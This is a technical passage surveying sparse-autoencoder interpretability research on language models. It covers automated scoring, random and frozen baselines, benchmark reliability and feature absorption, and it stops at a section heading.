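Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, which are 512 and 1,024 dimensions wide. They compared the average score of 150 latents with the averages for 150 original dimensions, 150 random directions, and the directions from principal components analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of values differs as much as possible from a bell curve. They set negative values to zero for the original dimensions and the random directions, so the latents' advantage over those two baselines can't be explained by their having no negative values.

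The latents scored well above every alternative in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the decline may partly reflect a weakness in the scoring, since latents in late layers are often best explained by their effect on the model's output, which GPT-4 was not given. They found a readable latent in the final layer that promotes closing parentheses, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the latents or the scores get worse.

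The original dimensions were no more interpretable than random directions, as the rotation argument predicts for the residual stream. More surprisingly, dictionaries with fewer latents than the embedding has dimensions scored about as well for readability as larger ones, though the larger ones reproduced more of each vector. ICA, the best of the alternatives, doesn't use extra directions either. Readable latents alone are therefore not evidence of superposition, and much of the gain in readability may come from choosing better directions rather than more of them.

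In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic made the harder comparison with neurons. They studied a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons, one of which responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors. They excluded 168 dead latents and another 292 that almost never activated from their analysis.

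One of the researchers scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He gave each interpretation up to 14 points, with up to 3 for his confidence in it, 5 for how well it fitted the strongly activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the latent makes more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that he usually couldn't form a hypothesis about a neuron.

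One rater's taste seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. But he had helped build the method, and he may sometimes have recognised a latent by how rarely it activates. Automated scoring by Anthropic's model Claude also favoured the latents. In a further test, Claude used its descriptions of latents and neurons to predict which tokens each one makes more likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50. The SAE's training never uses the model's output, so that training can't explain the agreement between the descriptions and the model's output.

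Bricken and colleagues first tried to make the neurons themselves sparse by training models in which only one neuron was active at a time, but found that the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which is followed by a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. An SAE avoids this particular incentive because it minimises squared error rather than cross-entropy.

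As a control, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the language model, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. The latents of this SAE had a higher median automated score than those from the trained model. Many of them activated on a single token, such as "span" or "file", which makes them very easy to describe. Among the other latents, those from the trained model scored higher, and the human rater also preferred the trained model's latents overall. A high automated score may therefore reflect patterns in the text that any network would pass along, and is weak evidence of what a particular model has learned.

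### Strong and weak activations

Cunningham and colleagues have GPT-4 describe a latent from its strongest activations only. A latent could activate most strongly on bridges and more weakly on recipes and tax law, and GPT-4 would still describe it as a bridge latent. According to Bricken and colleagues, many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who sees only their top examples.

To remedy this, they divided the range between zero and each latent's maximum activation into equal intervals and drew examples from every interval, both for the human rater and for Claude. Claude wrote each description from 49 examples, only ten of which came from the top interval. Ten others showed the tokens that activated the latent most strongly in different contexts, so that Claude could distinguish a latent for "the" in machine learning texts from one for "the" in general. Claude then used the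 description to predict activations for 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Even with examples from the whole range, latents scored well above neurons.

Sampling in this way also showed that the objection is partly right. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. Even 25 per cent is almost 200 times the base rate, but it means that three quarters of the weak activations are on other text. Latents in general fitted their interpretations less well at low activation. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction may be at a slight angle to that of the true feature. They also argue that strong activations matter more because they affect the output more, although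 they can make a firm case for this only in a model with one layer.

A description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit from the work of Bills and colleagues that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every "stop" still scored highly. Gao and colleagues call this an illusion of interpretability, citing Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) for the term.

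A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a latent activates on "stop" only in "don't stop", and that activations and predictions are either on or off. If the 640 test tokens include ten cases of "don't stop" and one other "stop", predicting activation on every "stop" gives a correlation of 0.95. If other uses of "stop" are nine times as common as "don't stop" in ordinary text, the same prediction gives a correlation of only 0.32 on that text. The test overstates the score because half of its fragments were chosen for containing strong activations. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents activate less often and are more specific.

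Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each test example by how common its kind is in real text. The scores of many latents fell close to zero, while those of neurons fell less. They don't take this as evidence in favor of neurons. Most latents are active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight goes to random examples on which the latent is inactive, and a description with even a small rate of false positives scores very poorly. This is a good reason not to use the weighted score to compare latents with neurons, but it also suggests that many descriptions with decent unweighted scores would poorly predict where the latent activates in normal text.

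Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the two kinds of error separately. They used an automatic method that needs little compute and describes a latent as a set of short token sequences, some with wildcards. The method starts from a passage that activates the latent, cuts it down to the shortest ending that still does so, and checks which of the remaining tokens can be replaced. Precision is the share of matches on which the latent is active, and recall is the share of the latent's activations that the sequences match. One latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another had 0.06 and 0.05. The second might still have a meaning that token sequences can't capture, so the method is more reliable for confirming that a latent has a simple meaning than for showing that it has no meaning.

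### Production models

The 2023 experiments used tiny models, and it wasn't clear that the method would work on commercial ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance.

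Latents remained more interpretable than neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote and tested descriptions for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and the latents scored significantly higher. Most latents were also not copies of neurons. For 82 per cent of those checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. The comparison is a little uneven because the latents come from the residual stream and the neurons from the MLPs that feed into it.

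The concepts were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One latent activates on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activates on division by zero and other invalid operations, so "errors in code" describes it much better than "typos". Another activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the SAE's training data contained only text.

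*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) says a latent can be interpreted by finding the inputs that activate it most or by intervening on it. Templeton and colleagues did both. When they forced the code-error latent to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. These results are good evidence that the model uses the direction in roughly the way the description suggests. However, they chose latents that were easy to interpret, so their examples don't show how a typical latent behaves. They also found it hard to measure whether a latent activates every time its concept is present.

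What a single latent means depends partly on the size of the dictionary. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. A concept was likely to have its own latent only if its frequency in the training text was above roughly one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to be likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest SAE had only about 12 million, because 65 per cent of its latents were dead.

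Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4 with far fewer dead latents. To measure how much the SAE missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power. On an older measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero, the same SAE scores 98.2 per cent. That measure overstates the SAE's quality because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model completely. So even if every latent were perfectly readable, the latents together would leave out much of what GPT-4 uses.

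Since these 2024 results, researchers have put SAEs to many uses. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites papers that use them to remove knowledge from language models, filter training data, steer refusals and build retrieval systems. A latent can be useful for tasks like these even if it has more than one meaning, so the popularity of SAEs is weak evidence that single latents are readable.

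### One vector for a whole text

Search engines often use a different kind of embedding, in which one vector represents a whole document. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on such vectors for the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and, separately, 153,000 machine-learning papers. An OpenAI model had embedded each abstract as a 1,536-dimensional vector. For each field, they focused on three SAEs, which ranged from 3,072 latents with 16 active per abstract to 9,216 latents with 64 active, and none of these SAEs had dead latents.

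Their scoring differs from the token version because an abstract has a single activation for each latent. GPT-4o wrote a label for the latent based on the five abstracts with the highest activations and some on which the latent was inactive. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then used the label to rate six more abstracts one at a time, three that activated the latent and three that did not. Each rating, from −1 to 1, gave its confidence that the abstract would activate the latent. The score is the correlation between these ratings and whether the latent was active, so the model doesn't need to predict the strength of the activation. The three active abstracts were chosen at random rather than from those with the highest activations, so a label that fits only the strongest examples should score lower.

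The median scores were between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning and between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics. A model that is always fully confident and gets one of the six abstracts wrong scores 0.71, so with a typical machine-learning label, the model made roughly one mistake in six. The difference is large given that the embedding model and method were the same for both fields. Perhaps astrophysics papers divide more cleanly into topics, such as types of star or telescope, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that.

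We can't compare these numbers with the seemingly much worse 0.33 or 0.55 of Cunningham and colleagues' latents, because the tests are too different. Three of the six abstracts in each test activate the latent, while in the smallest SAE the average latent is active on only 0.5 per cent of abstracts. Suppose a label leads the model to accept every abstract that activates the latent and also 10 per cent of those that don't. The model would get all six right 73 per cent of the time. But across the whole collection, only about 5 per cent of the abstracts it accepted would activate the latent. This is the "stop" problem again, and it is worse here because a random inactive abstract is usually about something quite different from the active ones.

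Scores were higher for SAEs with fewer latents and fewer active at once. O'Neill and colleagues think this is because such SAEs learn coarser concepts, which are easier to label. They also found groups of latents within a single SAE in which a broad "parent" covers several narrower "children". A high score may therefore reflect a latent's breadth, and training an SAE to maximise the score could produce a dictionary of general topics.

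The latents of whole-text embeddings seem readable, in that a short label usually separates abstracts that activate a latent from random ones. They are probably less precise than the best latents for single tokens. A rater can see that the Arabic latent activates on Arabic characters and stops at the next English word, but an abstract's activation could come from its subject, its method or its tone, and the rater has no way to see which. Running the same six-abstract test on the 1,536 original dimensions would show how much of the readability comes from the SAE, since abstracts from a single field might be fairly easy to sort along many directions.

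## Comparing sparse autoencoders with partly random ones

A high interpretability score means little if a dictionary that has learned almost nothing scores nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues checked for this first on synthetic data, where they knew the true features and could count how many an SAE found. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real models they compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that kept some weights at or near their random starting values.

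### Recovering known features

The synthetic embeddings have 100 dimensions and contain 3,200 features, each a random direction. To make an embedding, Korznikov and colleagues switched each feature on or off at random, with about 20 on at a time, then multiplied each active feature's direction by a positive strength and added up the results. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the number of features and the approximate number active at a time. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's dictionary direction is above 0.8.

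When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (3 of the 3,200 for BatchTopK), even though their reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance. This is strange, given how similar BatchTopK is to TopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit on each input makes training less likely to settle on other directions, but they did not test this.

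In real models, some features are far more common than others. A second version of the data imitated this, with the most common features active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three designs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

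The feature frequencies explain much of this. Under the distribution used here, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activations, while the rarer half accounts for less than 1 per cent. An SAE could miss that half completely and its explained variance would barely change.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

Dictionary size explains the failures in the first version better than rarity does. A large dictionary offers so many combinations of directions that some of them will fit almost anything, and rarity can't explain the failures because every feature in that version was equally common.

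In 100 dimensions, a random direction usually has a cosine between −0.2 and 0.2 with a given embedding. But the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.34, so it accounts for 0.34², or 12 per cent, of the embedding's squared length. We can subtract that part and look for the direction that best fits the remainder. If each round removes about 10 per cent of the remaining squared length, 20 rounds leave about 12 per cent of the original. So 20 directions that had no part in generating an embedding can reconstruct most of it. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the elephant example, where the diagonal gave a nearly perfect reconstruction while the "animal" latent stayed at zero.

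An ordinary SAE chooses its latents in a single pass, so it can't search this thoroughly. The Matching Pursuit SAE can, because it picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench* that this improved reconstruction without helping the SAE learn the true features.

Their benchmark is also a more realistic test than independent random features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, and some tend to occur together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The recovery score is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, after pairing each latent with a different feature to maximize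 the total. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery scores despite relatively poor reconstructions, and no design recovered all the features.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and got nearly the opposite ranking. TopK came first, with an average cosine of 0.64 at k = 20 and 0.83 at k = 100, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK, which accounts for part of the disagreement. Korznikov and colleagues also score recovery differently, averaging over all true features, including any that the SAE has too few latents to cover. But neither difference clearly explains why Matryoshka fell from first to last, so it is still unsettled which design recovers the most features. In these runs, the designs with better reconstructions also tended to recover more features, so explained variance is of some use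 for comparing SAEs, but it can't show that a particular SAE has found the true features. BatchTopK, for example, explained 80 per cent of the variance at k = 20 with an average cosine of only 0.32.

Korznikov and colleagues note that theorists of dictionary learning had reason to expect this, because finding the best dictionary is computationally intractable in general and, under weak assumptions, the data don't determine a unique one.

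### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For the tests on real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose embeddings have 2,304 dimensions. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values. Training can change only when each latent is active and how strongly.
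- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder's weights keep their random starting values, so each latent measures the embedding along a random direction. Training sets the threshold above which the latent becomes active and the dictionary direction that it then contributes.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the dictionary directions start at random and can move, but after each training step the program pulls back any direction whose cosine with its starting value has fallen below 0.8.

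They gave GPT-4o-mini a description of a latent and a set of passages, half of which activated that latent. They judged interpretability by how accurately the model could pick out the ones that did. Random guessing would score 0.5. They also used two tests that need labelled data.

Sparse probing tests whether a concept is concentrated in one or a few latents. For a labelled concept such as "this text is in French", it compares each latent's average activation on examples with and without the concept and selects the k latents with the largest differences. It then trains a linear classifier on those latents alone and measures its accuracy on new examples. With k = 1, a high score means a single latent is nearly enough to detect the concept. The concepts here were professions, product categories, sentiment, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Guessing would again score 0.5.

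RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether changing latents changes one fact without disturbing others. For example, it takes the latents for the token "Paris" and uses a trained mask to select which of their values to replace with those for "Tokyo". The SAE decodes the result back into the residual stream, and the language model continues the text. The edit works if the continuation places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

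The restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as the fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics don't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not a rejection of SAEs.

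No single restricted SAE achieved all three scores, however. The interpretability and RAVEL figures come from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing figure from the frozen decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
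| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The SAE with a frozen decoder came close to the fully trained SAE on probing, but on RAVEL it lost most of its advantage over making no edit. The soft-frozen decoder came close on RAVEL but did worse on probing. With JumpReLU, the two fully frozen versions explained about 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the fully trained SAE. TopK did well on the synthetic data, but on Gemma it showed the same pattern as the other designs, with its frozen versions not far behind the fully trained one.

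Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at a later layer of Gemma and on the larger Llama-3-8B, with three random seeds each. Across all the restricted versions, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in 30 of 30 comparisons, higher probing accuracy in 21 and a higher RAVEL score in 20. Three seeds are enough to detect only fairly large or consistent differences, so it is too strong to say that the restricted versions "match" the fully trained SAE. The extra RAVEL results are also weak evidence, because every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53 at the later Gemma layer and on Llama, which is about what an edit that changed nothing would score.

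### How much the restricted versions can learn

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. That may sound like a tight restriction, but in 2,304 dimensions it leaves a lot of freedom. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Suppose that training wants to turn a random direction s towards a true feature f that is perpendicular to it. The soft-frozen decoder allows

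d = 0.8s + 0.6f

which has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with s, as required. Its cosine with f is now 0.6, about 30 times what chance would typically give. Every latent can do this, for any feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁵, so the soft-frozen decoder almost certainly can't represent the feature exactly. The decoder may still learn something about the feature, since a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to it may be good enough for a readable latent.

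Results with tighter limits support their view better. When each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting position, or stay within about 18 degrees of it, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even then, a direction can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature that was originally perpendicular to it. They also found that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 per cent of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to where they started. So a fully trained SAE may also get most of its reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions, although these measurements cover only the first tenth of training.

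A more basic problem is that both decoder restrictions leave the encoder free to learn, and the encoder alone determines which inputs activate a latent. The interpretability score and sparse probing depend only on those activations. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed this by shuffling the dictionary directions of a trained SAE so that each latent had the wrong one. The interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and probing accuracy with five latents at 0.86, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A random decoder can affect the interpretability and probing scores only indirectly, through what the encoder learns during training. Good scores with a frozen decoder therefore don't show that readable latents can arise without learning.

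The frozen encoder is a better control for readability, and its latents were much less readable than fully trained ones. Only about 30 per cent scored above 0.7, whereas fully trained latents averaged 0.90. Still, 30 per cent is a lot for random directions, and some of those latents had descriptions as specific as those of trained latents. A few well-chosen examples from an SAE are therefore not evidence that its training worked.

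Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusting only a threshold so that its L0 matched that of the trained SAE. It did worse on all six metrics he tried. Interpretability fell from 0.79 to 0.69, probing with five latents from 0.86 to 0.74, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. Training therefore makes an SAE's latents more readable, but an SAE that has learned nothing about the model can still score 0.69 on interpretability or 0.74 on probing. To judge how good such scores are, readers need to see those of a random SAE with the same width and L0.

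### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared these with SAEs of the same kind trained on Pythia models before any training, and on models whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In some of the models with replaced weights, they kept the original token embeddings.

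Another language model then wrote a description of each latent, was given passages with certain tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens were ones that activate the latent. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the trained version had a clearer advantage for the smallest models.

Another control by Heap and colleagues helps explain this. They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so "cat" had a different vector in each sentence. Interpretability scores fell almost to chance. But a random network gives every "cat" the same initial vector, and its layers don't erase that regularity. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "cat" that is easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about cats.

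Multiplying by a single random matrix W preserves sparse structure in the input. If the input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then the output is Wx = (WD)z. The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse weights z stay the same. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers may make their inputs look more sparse. They leave open whether preserving sparse structure or adding to it matters more in transformers.

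They did find a measurable difference between the latents of trained and random models. For each latent, they added up its activation on each distinct token and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. A latent active only on "cat" has an entropy of zero, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise like this. This agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found in their shuffled one-layer model, where many latents activated on a single token.

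As with that one-layer model, a high score is therefore weak evidence of what a much larger model has learned. The latents may still be readable, though. A latent for "cat" in a random network does mean one thing, and it would easily pass the intrusion test. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random transformer provides. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title emphasizes the metrics.

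The result may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a chess experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one. They suggest that words for specific concepts are naturally rare, so sparsity and meaning already go together in raw text, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. If so, the random-network control matters most for data whose raw inputs already correspond to nameable things.

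### Noise in the benchmarks

Sparse probing, RAVEL and an automated interpretability score all belong to SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs on language models. Chanin, who is one of its authors, audited six of its metrics. He first scored one published Gemma SAE five times with different seeds. Since the SAE was the same each time, all the variation came from the metric. From this he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, if each is scored once, before the difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level:

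| Metric | Average score | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

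A frozen SAE can appear to match a trained one partly because the test is too noisy to tell them apart. In sparse probing, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 would be too small to be reliable if these were single scores, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged them over three seeds. They computed interpretability in a single run on 200 latents. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of latents, a difference measured on 200 must be about 0.036 to be reliable, which is larger than the gap between the reported scores of 0.87 and 0.90.

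The last two metrics in the table have worse problems than noise. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of several professions, switches off the latents that matter most to one of them, and measures how much more this degrades that classifier than the others.

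Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. When the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued, which would imply that less training makes a better SAE. With the usual setting of ten latents, the spurious correlation score still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. On SynthSAEBench, a perfect SAE built from the true features also had a lower spurious correlation score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

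Sparse probing did better on the same synthetic data. Its accuracy generally rose as the dictionary matched the true features more closely, but was mostly unrelated to that match when the probed features were ones the SAE was too small to include. However, accuracy saturates early. With 16 latents, accuracy at detecting single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their average cosines with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore be nearly perfect even when the SAE's directions are far from the true features, which is consistent with the results for frozen decoders.

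Researchers who develop SAEs usually want to compare close variants of one design. To imitate this, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each and measured how much of the variation in each score came from the variant rather than the seed or the moment in training. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly separated the variants. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the share of latents that are alive. The other three are the combined RAVEL score and two scores for sparse probing on 113 datasets, one with a single latent and one with five.

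The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the metrics that measure more than reconstruction. Averaging over 113 datasets instead of 5 should alone cut independent noise to about a fifth. The difference needed for a reliable comparison fell further, to about a ninth, perhaps because this version also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularise each classifier. But the choice of variant accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in its scores among the Matryoshka SAEs, so someone with a single run of each variant could easily pick the wrong one.

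## Whether a labelled dimension tracks its concept

A latent with the label "starts with S" can fail to match it in two ways. It may activate on tokens that don't start with S, or it may stay inactive on tokens that do. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the concept is present. Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent is active. A made-up count over 10,000 tokens shows how far apart the two can be:

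| | Starts with S | Doesn't start with S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Latent inactive | 300 | 9,490 | 9,790 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is 200/210, or 95 per cent, but sensitivity is 200/500, or 40 per cent. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 0.56.

This latent misses most of its concept, but its top examples don't show this. They all come from the first row, so almost all of them are S words. An automated interpretability score would barely reflect the problem either. Suppose a language model is given the label and has to classify equal numbers of tokens as active or inactive. It gets 95 per cent of the active tokens right and misclassifies only the 3 per cent of inactive tokens that start with S, so its accuracy is 96 per cent.

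Measuring sensitivity requires knowing where the concept occurs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know this for every feature in their synthetic benchmark, so they can compute each latent's precision and recall directly. For a real language model, researchers need a concept that is easy to label without error, such as spelling.

### The first-letter task

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of single-token words. For each letter they trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses all dimensions of the embedding. They then used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, to find the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents per letter were clearly more similar to the probe than the rest, but no SAE's latents matched the probes' F1 scores. Letter latents tended to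 have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

Feature splitting explains some of the shortfall. One SAE had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this much of a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and someone who wants "starts with L" can combine them.

Feature absorption is harder to spot. One latent looked like a good detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent that responds to "short" and its variants was active instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main latent would have. Setting it to zero damaged the model's spelling of "short"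 far more than setting any other latent to zero. The damage disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction before setting it to zero. This is good evidence that the "short" latent was encoding the initial S in place of the main one.

The sparsity objective rewards this arrangement whenever one feature implies another, as "comma" implies "punctuation". Chanin and colleagues showed this with synthetic data in which a general feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one. If each feature has its own latent, the pair adds 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to the average L0. If instead the specific latent's direction is the sum of both features' directions, and the general latent stays inactive whenever the specific one is active, the reconstruction is still perfect but the pair adds only 0.20 +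 0.05 = 0.25. The average L1 norm also falls, from 0.30 to 0.27, if the latents' directions have length 1.

The SAE learned the second arrangement. Its general latent had perfect precision but only 80 per cent sensitivity. When the features occurred independently, the SAE gave each its own latent, because a direction that combines both features is wrong whenever the specific feature occurs alone.

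To measure how often this happens in language models, Chanin and colleagues counted the words whose letter the probe classified correctly while all of that letter's latents were inactive and a single other latent carried the information. The absorption rate is this count divided by the total number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, which means that more specific latents had replaced the letter's latents for about half of those words.

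The original measure undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several latents absorb the concept together or the main latent is only weakly active. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a fractional score that counts partial absorption and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

Spelling may be an unusually bad case, since the first letter of "short", like that of thousands of other tokens, never changes. But absorption also affects latents that track meanings. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and other female words. With 1,000 latents, its counterpart was inactive on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

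### What Matryoshka training fixes

Matryoshka training removes much of the incentive for absorption by making the early latents reconstruct the input without the later ones. At the same width and L0 as the BatchTopK SAE above, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 and needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. But explained variance fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. The two designs had comparable automated interpretability scores, as expected if missed cases barely affect such scores.

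Absorption is not the only cause of low sensitivity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a test that needs neither a labelled concept nor a description. A language model reads 15 passages that activate a latent and writes ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Among the latents tested in an SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

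The latent's failure to activate on some of the new passages doesn't seem to be due to the quality of those passages. Human raters, who did not know which passages were which, found 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate it.

Only 6 per cent of the readable latents did this badly, but Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents with too few examples and latents that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples, and only about a fifth of their original sample was left. They also found that wider SAEs were less sensitive, with averages of 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width for Matryoshka SAEs, so nesting does not fully solve the problem.

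### Competition for a fixed number of places

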